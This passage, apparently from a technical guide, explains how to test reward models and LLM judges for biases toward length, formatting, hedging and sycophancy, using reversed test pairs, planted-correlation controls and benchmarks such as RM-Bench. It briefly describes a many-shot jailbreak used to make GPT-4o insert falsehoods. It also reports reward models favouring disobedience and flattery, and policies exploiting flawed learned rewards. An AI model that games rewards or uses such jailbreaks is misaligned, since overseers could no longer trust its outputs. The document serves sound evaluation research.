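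The sensitivity rate leaves out judgements that go from wrong to right. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 judgements went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance, so much of this model's 11.4% sensitivity may be a reaction to rewriting in general. For the Instruct model, 588 judgements went from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

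The filter may also have made the test too easy. If a feature misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, its choice would differ from the human label and the filter would remove the pair, even though such pairs are the most useful. The length test lost 42% of its pairs, more than any other. Some of that loss is ordinary disagreement with the labels, since even the strongest judges disagreed with at least a fifth of the labels on the benchmark's unfiltered pairs.

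The gender and race results need a further control. A statement of identity is irrelevant to most answers, so a reward model might penalise it for being out of place. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence instead, such as "I am left-handed", would show how much of the drop is due to gender or race.

### Checking the rewrites

| Check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| The meaning is the same | A rewrite adds a fact, drops a step, corrects an error or answers a question that it should only have reworded |
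| The intended attribute moved | Readers can't tell which version has more of it, or a measurement such as word count barely changes |
| Other attributes stayed still | Formatting, spelling or confidence differs between the two versions |
| The result does not depend on the writer | The effect shrinks or reverses when a model from another family does the rewriting |

Software can do part of the first check. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), a method for combining the scores of several language-model judges, keeps only rewrites that pass automatic checks. When shortening a text, for instance, the rewriting model must preserve its claims, sentiment and numbers. Shin and Sala also show that errors in the rewrites matter more when the feature has only a weak effect on the judges' scores, so tests for subtle biases need the pairs with the fewest errors.

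Automatic checks will miss some bad rewrites. Reber and colleagues found that when a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until they instructed it not to answer. Some attributes also make no sense for some responses, and those responses should be left out. For example, when asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

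People should therefore read a sample. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the filtered JudgeBiasBench pairs and found that the feature was present in 95% and that the better response was still better in 97%. The weakest results were for sycophancy, which was present in 13 of 16 pairs, and formatting, where the quality order was preserved in 14 of 16. However, the students could see the original label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Judgments from readers who can't see the label are stronger evidence.

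Developers can detect some unintended changes by comparing the scores of the original and the version that has been rewritten twice. Both should have the same amount of the attribute, so a large difference in score means that rewriting changed something else. That is why the test pair should consist of the two rewritten versions, with the original discarded. The comparison won't reveal a change that appears and disappears with the attribute, such as the headings in the earlier example, so developers should also measure the other features on their list in both rewritten versions.

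The model that rewrites the responses should come from a different family than the reward model's underlying language model, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models. The model that filters the pairs should differ from both. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested whether using one model for both writing and filtering had affected its training data. GPT-4o had written the responses and then discarded 11.9% of them. A Qwen model that repeated the filtering agreed with GPT-4o 83.7% of the time, which the paper treats as reassuring. But a filter that accepted everything would have agreed 88.1% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the two models rejected the same pairs.

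As with hand edits, harmless paraphrases provide a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing the gender altered 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% was not evidence that the model was particularly sensitive to gender. Their main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the targeted edit. A developer testing a reward model could paraphrase both responses in this way, without changing the attribute, and count the judgements that switch. If the reward model is biased, editing the attribute should switch more judgements than paraphrasing does, and mostly in one direction.

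## Crossing correctness with style where answers can be checked

A language model can rewrite a response in almost any style, but someone still has to decide which version is better, and human judges may share the bias being tested. Tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with an answer key or functions with unit tests, avoid this problem. A developer can take one correct and one incorrect response to such a task, write each in several styles, and compare every correct version with every incorrect one. The answer key or unit tests determine which response is better, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about length.

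### How RM-Bench makes its errors

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to four domains. Older benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by favouring the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses except on harmful requests, which make up about a fifth of the prompts.

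| Domain | Source of the incorrect response | Basis for the label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o adds a factual error to its own correct answer | Human fact-checking | 129 |
| Maths | GPT-4o attempts the problem several times and gets it wrong at least once | Answer key | 529 |
| Code | Same as maths | Unit tests | 228 |
| Safety, harmless requests | GPT-4o refuses after an instruction to be overcautious | Refusing is wrong | 157 |
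| Safety, harmful requests | An uncensored Llama model complies | Complying is wrong | 284 |

The chat errors took the most work. The researchers started with questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general prompts, and discarded 286 that were unrelated to factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?" To get GPT-4o to insert falsehoods, they used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt with so many examples of unwanted behaviour that the model continues the pattern. Theirs had 23 examples of corrupted sentences, including one in which the human knee has three cruciate ligaments. Annotators then dropped any prompt whose correct answer contained an error or whose incorrect answer didn't.

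GPT-4o's usual answers are long and formatted in Markdown, so the originals serve as the most elaborate of three style levels. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. For chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens in the original, 351 in the plain-text version and 40 in the concise one.

One prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer is that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one replaces superposition with entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a short version of the correct answer 4.48 and a short version of the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

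### The three-by-three grid

Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026), which describes the benchmark's scoring, counts about 1,330 prompts, so there are roughly 12,000 comparisons in all. Here is a grid with invented accuracies:

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | 74% | 38% | 26% |
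| **Correct: detailed** | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | 96% | 85% | 70% |

RM-Bench reports three averages:

- Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style: (92 + 96 + 85) / 3 = 91%.
- Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where the styles match: (74 + 72 + 70) / 3 = 72%.
- Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style: (38 + 26 + 53) / 3 = 39%.

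That makes the hard cells the reversed group and the easy cells the aligned group. Because both groups use the same six responses, a difference between their scores can't come from one group having harder prompts or subtler errors, as it could with pairs selected from human votes.

Suppose a reward model adds q points for correctness and d points for a more elaborate style. Its margin is q + d on an easy pair, q on a normal pair and q − d on a hard pair. It gets the hard pair wrong whenever d is larger than q, which can happen because it weights style too heavily or because it barely detects the error. Accuracy on normal pairs helps distinguish these two causes, since the margin there doesn't depend on d.

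Comparing cells on opposite sides of the diagonal shows which aspect of style matters. In the invented grid, swapping the concise and detailed styles changes accuracy from 38% to 92%, a 54-point gap that comes from length. Swapping detailed plain text and Markdown gives a 32-point gap, mostly from formatting. This second comparison doesn't fully separate formatting from length, because the Markdown versions are also longer, by about 20% for correct chat answers and 44% for maths.

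The hard score can mislead when reported alone. In the 2024 results, a Tulu model trained on HH-RLHF had the highest hard accuracy of 36 models, 69.6%, but ranked 21st on overall accuracy. On maths it scored 64.7% on hard pairs, 50.6% on normal pairs and 38.0% on easy pairs. It could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and tended to choose the simpler style.

Two details of the construction matter to anyone copying it. Incorrect chat answers are longer than correct ones at the two detailed levels (406 tokens against 351 in plain text), so length slightly favours the wrong answer even in the normal chat pairs. GPT-4o also rewrote the concise versions twice and the Markdown versions not at all, so the correct response in a hard pair has always been rewritten more than the incorrect one. Summarising a response can remove a necessary step, and Liu, Yao and colleagues describe checks on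 the original responses but no separate check after the restyling. A developer should therefore run the answer key or unit tests on all six versions.

### Hard scores in 2026

Liu and colleagues ran all the hard pairs on the same five public reward models they tested on Arena-StyleConflict, again before editing the models. The models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the largest reward models.

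| Reward model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 50.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 93.7% | 48.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 44.6% |
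| Mean | 26.0% | 32.4% | 40.9% | 84.7% | 52.5% |

The overall mean of 52.5% is close to chance only because it combines a high score on safety, which supplies a third of the pairs, with scores well below chance on everything else. Without safety, the mean would be 36.5%.

The method of averaging also affects comparisons over time. The same model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 34.9% in the 2024 results and 44.6% in the 2026 results. The 2024 average gave the four domains equal weight, while the 2026 average gives every pair equal weight, which gives safety more weight than chat. With equal weight for each domain, RM-Mistral-7B would score 37.8% in 2026 and the five models would average 46.0%. The chat questions also seem to have changed. RM-Bench gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in its text and 129 in its table. The 2024 chat scores correspond to whole numbers of correct judgements only with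 183 prompts, and the 2026 scores only with 129.

### Length in school mathematics

The lengthened maths answers of Fein and colleagues, mentioned earlier, come from a smaller version of the same design. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, 100 times. They sampled one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, then had the model lengthen the correct one. Each problem has a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words).

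None of the five reward models they tested met their standard of ignoring length when correctness is held fixed:

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
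| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, but it appeared competent when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models were less accurate in that case. Some of this drop may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model that pads a solution to 477 words can introduce mistakes in the intermediate steps even if the final answer is still correct.

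The triplets do not include a verbose incorrect answer. Comparing one with the concise correct answer would give the usual length-reversed pair, which is the most likely to expose DeBERTa's bias directly. The triplets already include the pair that would expose a bias against length, a verbose correct answer and a shorter incorrect one. Developers may not know in advance whether a reward model favors long or short answers, so they should build all four combinations of correctness and length.

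These results seem to conflict with RM-Bench, possibly because the two tests vary length in different ways. Three of the models that penalised verbosity belong to the Skywork-V2 series, yet another model from that series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, got only 31.5% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs right, which suggests that it gives elaborate answers higher scores. RM-Bench shortens a full answer by summarising it, while Fein and colleagues lengthen a complete answer by padding it. A reward model could penalise padding and still score a full explanation above a summary. RM-Bench also adds formatting, and the tasks differ. A test report should therefore state how the test varied length, because "length bias" alone is too vague.

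### Hedging, agreement and answer order

The same study used questions with known answers to test other features. It tested overconfidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. By its standard, a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect one and a direct incorrect one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

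The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to each question. It used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so the model couldn't be deferring to the user simply because it didn't know the answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred the response that agreed with it in between 23.7% (Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a much newer model than DeBERTa, did so in 58.3%.

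The order of a question's options also mattered. When the options appeared in a sentence, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. The difference was 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and zero on selected BigBench tasks. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models generally favoured the first.

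Their fifth measurement concerns the style of particular language models and doesn't check responses against correct answers. For 4,800 responses to real user prompts, they calculated how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Reward is therefore associated with a model's typical phrasing, but that phrasing may also go with better or worse content. Crossing model style with correctness would separate the effects of phrasing and content.

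LLM judges can be tested the same way. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to embellish incorrect answers and strip down correct ones, producing 500 pairs for each of three features. The table shows how often three judges chose the correct answer under an ordinary prompt.

| Feature given to the incorrect answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
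|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations and institutions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Confident wording, with the correct answer hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting, with the correct answer plain | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The first two tests both draw their questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Gemma scored 92.8% on one, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain its 51.0% on the other. In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, formatting was a serious problem for reward models, and citations of authority rarely changed their judgements. The tests differ in both content and type of judge, so a feature that is harmless in one setting may not be harmless in another. These tests also lack aligned pairs, so they can't detect whether a model is biased against citations or formatting.

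### Reversing the cues in an existing benchmark

A benchmark with checkable answers can contain an unintended confounder. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed one in the maths section of RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect solution puts it under a "# Answer" heading. A reward model could score 100% on this section by favouring boxed answers.

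Swapping the two formats while leaving the mathematics unchanged cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in the highlighted case. The original section was therefore a purely aligned test, and the swap supplied the missing reversed group. Since 73% is still well above chance, the reward model had also learned something about the mathematics, but the original test overstated how much. Raw scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, as expected from a format preference. Tabulating the two formats against the labels would have exposed the problem before anyone ran a model.

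Their second reversal uses code. They add the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct Python program and "# good" after every line of an incorrect one. Comments don't change what a program does, so the unit tests would give the same results and the labels still hold. A milder version adds "# bad" to both programs. Comparing the two versions shows whether a reward model is responding to the misleading contrast or just to clutter. Few real programs contain such comments, but a policy in training could learn to add comments praising its code if that raised its score.

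A third test appends the incorrect program to the correct one and vice versa. Each program ends with a return statement, so the added lines never run. The two responses contain the same code in a different order, and the reward model has to identify which part runs.

Most of reWordBench's 28 transformations don't reverse the correlation between style and quality. The paraphrase test, for example, has a language model reword the prompt and both responses while keeping their meaning. If the better response was longer and more confident, it usually still will be, so style and quality stay aligned. The test checks whether the reward model ranks the pair the same way as before, so a model that always chose the longer response could pass easily.

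A large drop doesn't have to involve a confounder. Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model that lost 5.0 points on RewardBench's chat section after paraphrasing and an average of 15.9 points after the other chat transformations, which include typos, quotation marks and distracting instructions. The reversals apply only to maths and code, so they don't affect these figures. The larger drop probably reflects the model's reaction to unusual input. Such tests are still useful for choosing between models. Of seven public reward models that score each response separately, the one with the best RewardBench score lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations.

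### Tasks without an answer key

Advice, creative writing and most everyday conversation have no answer key, and a good result on mathematics or code may not carry over to them. RM-Bench's own domains show how much results can vary even among checkable tasks. These are the 2024 scores of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall accuracy at the time:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
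|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 60.8 points |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 59.2 points |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 45.2 points |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 6.8 points |
| Safety, harmful requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 1.8 points |

The hard scores for chat, maths and code are similar, but they have different causes. On chat, the model usually scores the correct answer higher when the styles match, but its strong preference for elaborate answers outweighs correctness when the wrong answer is more elaborate. On code, its accuracy is little better than chance even when the styles match, so a mild style preference is enough to decide the result. The styles also differ less for code, where a correct Markdown answer is 1.3 times as long as the concise version, compared with more than 10 times for chat.

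Safety scores are high because a refusal looks very different from compliance. A large reward for the right choice (q) can outweigh a style preference (d) even if the preference is no smaller. In a related test, Liu, Yao and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones on safety, but the scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily on maths and code.

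A single model's preference for style can also vary by domain. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 64.9% on easy maths pairs and 67.4% on hard ones, so style had almost no effect. On chat, it scored 92.4% on easy pairs and 23.7% on hard ones. A developer who tested it only on maths would have concluded that it had no style bias. The ranking of the five models in the 2026 table also changes between domains. InternLM2-7B-Reward is the best on hard maths pairs and fourth on chat, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B is the worst on maths and the best on chat.

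Even the chat domain covers only factual questions, since the researchers removed the rest. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measurements concern verifiable tasks, and Yin and colleagues say the same of their three new tests. Finding labels is only part of the difficulty with other kinds of task. Tone doesn't affect whether a maths solution is right, but it is much of what makes a letter of condolence good, so a developer can't vary the letter's tone and assume that the label stays the same.

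A failure on checkable tasks is still a warning for open-ended ones. If a reward model prefers a longer answer that contains a plain factual error, it may do worse where flaws are harder to see, because style has more influence on the decision when q is smaller. A pass is weaker evidence, since the model may have a style preference that appears only in other kinds of writing. Developers still need human-labeled pairs for those kinds of writing, and can use the checkable tests alongside them to find out whether a low score comes from the reward model or from doubtful labels.

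## Checking the test on a reward model with a known bias

Bad labels, awkward edits and uncontrolled features can all make a reversed test set misleading. A developer can look for these faults one by one, but a more direct check is to run the test on a reward model deliberately trained to have the bias. Laboratories call this a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. If the test doesn't detect the bias in that model, a good score on another reward model is little evidence that the other model is free of it.

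The check also needs a negative control, a reward model trained the same way but on data without the correlation. If this model also does badly on the reversed pairs, the pairs may be flawed.

### How to run the check

A developer can plant a correlation by inserting a cue, such as a set phrase, mainly into the better responses. The developer can also leave the text unchanged and select training pairs so that an existing feature, such as length, goes with the better response more often. Selection suits a length-reversed test because it can plant the length bias that the test is meant to detect. Flipping labels would work less well because the reward model would also learn to prefer worse answers.

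For length, the procedure could be:

1. Draw four training sets of equal size and similar topics, in which the longer response is the better one in 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of pairs. The 50% set is the negative control.
2. Train at least five reward models on each set, changing only the random seed.
3. Confirm the bias without using the test. Give each reward model pairs of rewritten answers that differ only in length, and count how often it prefers the longer one.
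4. Score every reward model on aligned and reversed pairs.
5. Check that the gap between the two accuracies grows with the strength of the planted correlation.

These invented results come from a test that works:

| Training pairs in which the longer response is better | Prefers the longer of two equal answers | Aligned accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 81% | 80% | 1 point |
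| 65% | 62% | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 80% | 79% | 91% | 58% | 33 points |
| 95% | 96% | 98% | 21% | 77 points |

The 65% row matters most because the preference for structure in the Skywork data was about that strong. A test that detects bias only in the 95% models would miss biases of ordinary strength. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap counts as detection, such as twice the usual difference between runs with different seeds.

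*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) similarly varies the strength of a correlation, using six training sets that differ in ρ, the probability that the type of prompt a user writes matches that user's objective. This correlation is between users and prompts, rather than between labels and a feature of the responses, but the same design works for both.

Step 3 matters because an attempt to plant a bias can fail. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned language models, not reward models, to have particular faults, and excluded the runs in which the fault did not appear. They dropped one planned fault because fewer than a fifth of 25 runs produced it. Excluding failed runs is sensible, but if a developer used the reversed test to identify them, any bias the test missed would look like a failed attempt to plant one, and the test would seem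 to catch every bias.

The separate measurement also shows whether the negative control is unbiased, since balanced preference pairs may not remove a bias inherited from the underlying language model.

### Breaking a correlation and reversing it

A test can break a planted correlation by making the cue equally common in better and worse responses, or reverse it by moving the cue to the worse ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a planted correlation to test its method, CausalRM. CausalRM splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts, computes the reward from one part only, and trains the other to carry no information about the reward.

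They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF. They call the phrase sycophantic, though it is just an eager opening that doesn't endorse any of the user's opinions. The underlying language model was already likely to produce the phrase, because they had first fine-tuned it on replies that began this way 80% of the time. For the test, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones.

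The table compares reward models trained and tested on the original data with those trained and tested on the altered data. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods for improving what a reward model learns.

| Reward model | Original data | Altered data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
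| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

On four other datasets, the standard model lost 5.8 points on average and CausalRM lost 1.1. The test clearly separates the methods, but it would be much more sensitive if it reversed the correlation instead of only breaking it. If the additions were independent, 21% of the test pairs had the phrase only in the chosen response, 21% had it only in the rejected one, and the other 58% gave no cue. A reward model that always followed the phrase would get half of the pairs with a cue right, so its accuracy would fall only from 70.6% to about 62%, compared with zero on a fully reversed test.

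The standard model fell below 62%, so it probably also became worse at judging pairs where the phrase couldn't help. The model may have learned less from the rest of the text because the phrase predicted so many training labels, or the phrase itself may make responses harder to judge. Running the altered test on models trained on the original data would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison changes the training data and the test together. A developer should therefore run both the biased and the unbiased reward model on both versions of the test.

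*RRM* (2024) plants the same phrase in only 10% of chosen responses and never in rejected ones, so the cue is rare but completely reliable. It then adds the phrase to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a language model's responses and has each reward model pick the best of N. Reward models trained with the paper's own method were less swayed by the phrase than those trained the ordinary way. Even at 5%, a reward model that always preferred the phrase would pick a response containing it 56% of the time when N is 16.

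In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) completely reversed a training correlation in their test data, although they did not test a reward model. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern. Tags in each prompt listed the topics the review covered, which made the cue easier to learn.

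The experiment included a negative control, a model trained on reviews without the correlation, and each condition was run at least ten times. The model with the planted correlation was less accurate on the reversed test than the control. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambience have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy, apparently because the model then had less need to learn the pattern as a general rule. The test could therefore detect a partial repair as well as the original fault.

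To measure reliance on the cue, Wichers and colleagues subtracted accuracy on the reversed test from accuracy on a test that matched the training pattern. This separates reliance on the cue from general skill at the task. They also used this difference to compare instructions given to the model before fine-tuning, which suggests a simple positive control for LLM judges. A developer could instruct the judge to favour longer answers and check whether the length-reversed test detects that bias.

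Some planted correlations do no visible harm because the cue never conflicts with the right answer in the test. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data with a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of examples. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates good answers, and two methods, DPO and KTO, that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. None of the 162 trained models they evaluated was a reward model. The table gives the average accuracy of three Llama models for two of the nine patterns.

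| Pattern in the training data | Method | 10% of examples | 90% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chosen answer to a question about a document is "no answer" | SFT | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| | KTO | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| | DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Correct maths solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | SFT | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| | KTO | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% |

A model that learns to reply "no answer" will get ordinary questions wrong, but one that learns to use the word "the" can still solve the problem, so its accuracy would stay the same even if it had learned the pattern perfectly. The tests covered a wider range of questions than the training data but did not reverse the patterns. The flat results for maths are therefore not evidence that the models ignored the cue. Comparing a reward model's scores for a correct solution without the words and an incorrect one with them could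 test this directly.

### Wrong generalisation or missing ability

As on RM-Bench, a reward model may score low on reversed pairs because it learned the wrong rule or because it lacks a needed ability. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) developed a way to distinguish the two in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, and for each one they trained a reward model on one kind of data (the source) and tested it on another (the target).

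Some of the shifts change only the subject or the difficulty, for example by training on Python problems and testing on US history. Others test for a particular mistake. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target, which completely reverses the length correlation.

Their measure, called elicitation, is

El = S / T

where S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is accuracy on the target after training on target data. T estimates how well the model could do if it had learned the right rule. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B scored 84% on US history, with an elicitation of 87%. T must therefore have been about 97%, so the model had nearly all the ability it needed and used most of it.

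Now suppose that a reward model scores 54% on two sets of reversed pairs, one about advanced maths and one about history:

| | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|
| S, after training on the source | 54% | 54% |
| T, after training on the target | 60% | 95% |
| Elicitation | 90% | 57% |

The history result suggests that the model learned a wrong rule, because the same model can reach 95% with suitable training. In maths, the model seems mainly to lack the necessary ability, and removing the bias would raise the score only slightly.

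However, elicitation is hard to interpret when T is low. A model that guessed at random would score 50% on the maths pairs and have an elicitation of 83%, because correct guesses count towards elicitation and half of all guesses on a two-way choice are correct. Clymer and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, (S − Z) / T, where Z is the accuracy of always choosing the response that is more predictable for the underlying language model.

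T can be too high when measured on a reversed test set. If the longer response is always better in the target data, a reward model trained on those data can score 100% by choosing the longer response. A developer could then mistake a missing ability for a wrong rule. For some targets, including those about sycophancy, Clymer and colleagues removed the misleading cue before measuring T. A developer with a length-reversed test could do the same by training and testing on pairs matched for length. Clymer and colleagues also limited training on the target data to 650 examples so that it would bring out existing abilities more than teach new ones, but they acknowledge that it may still teach some.

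They kept 15 of the 69 shifts as a benchmark, choosing varied ones on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised badly. Even the best method they tried was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. Because they selected difficult shifts, these results don't estimate how often reward models fail in general. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% when they trained on the target data instead, so a lack of ability explains little of the failure.

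The most worrying failures arose without a planted correlation. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, a reward model preferred responses that disobeyed the user when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across the target data, LLaMA-30B chose the less surprising response 70% of the time and the correct one only 66% of the time. The researchers found only weak evidence that this preference came from the source data. A negative control with balanced preference pairs may therefore still be biased.

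Running the check on small models could take less compute. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.90 with those of LLaMA-30B, and those of a 13-billion-parameter model at 0.95. All these models date from 2023 and are within about a factor of ten in size, so a developer should still repeat the check for at least one strength of the planted correlation on a model of the size they intend to use.

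### Tasks with a known true reward

In simulated control tasks, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can know for certain whether a learned reward is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three such tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between attempts at each task, with labels based on the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards.

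| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

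The learned rewards had serious faults but passed an ordinary held-out test, so a held-out test fails this kind of positive control. In all three tasks, the learned reward also scored the worse policy higher, which rules out the explanation that policy training had failed to find good behaviour. The two policies' behaviour therefore forms a natural reversed pair, though nobody could have collected it before training a policy on the learned reward.

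In the feeding task, the fault arose because most training attempts approached the mouth from the front. From that side, a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's meant that the spoon was closer, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference instead of a shorter distance. When the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the person's head, the difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising.

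Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved performance.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) later planted correlations on purpose in six tasks set in a small grid world. In three tasks, 90% of the training environments had a misleading arrangement. For example, the key the agent should fetch was usually yellow in training but could be any colour in the test, which breaks the correlation without reversing it. In the other three, the agent carried a glass of water that stopped rippling when the agent stood still, so calm water was correlated with having reached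 the goal.

On a task with lava to avoid, ordinary preference learning varied widely between runs, with a mean return of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds. A method that chose more informative comparisons had a mean of 17.7 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often a run learned the misleading goal. A positive control therefore needs several seeds, because the same data can produce a biased reward in one run and a sound one in another. If the bias takes hold in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it, while five runs have about a 1% chance.

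### Planted cues are easier to detect than natural ones

Planted correlations are usually much stronger than those in real preference data. In the training data of Yang and colleagues, when only one response had the planted phrase, that response was chosen about 94% of the time, assuming the phrase was added to each response independently. The ambience cue predicted the chosen response every time. The corresponding figures in the Skywork data were 65.5% for structure and 54.4% for jargon. A reward model that used only the cue would learn a margin of about 2.8 for the planted phrase, 0.6 for structure and 0.2 for jargon.

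A planted phrase also has the same words each time, while real flattery takes many forms and often comes with confidence or extra length. Africa and Mani, who reused the ambience task with 4,279 reversed test reviews, acknowledge that artificial faults may not represent the ones that arise naturally. Developers can make a planted cue more like a natural one by wording it in many ways, or by planting two related features and reversing only one of them. Wichers and colleagues made their cue less obvious in a second experiment, which used mentions of food and left out the topic tags.

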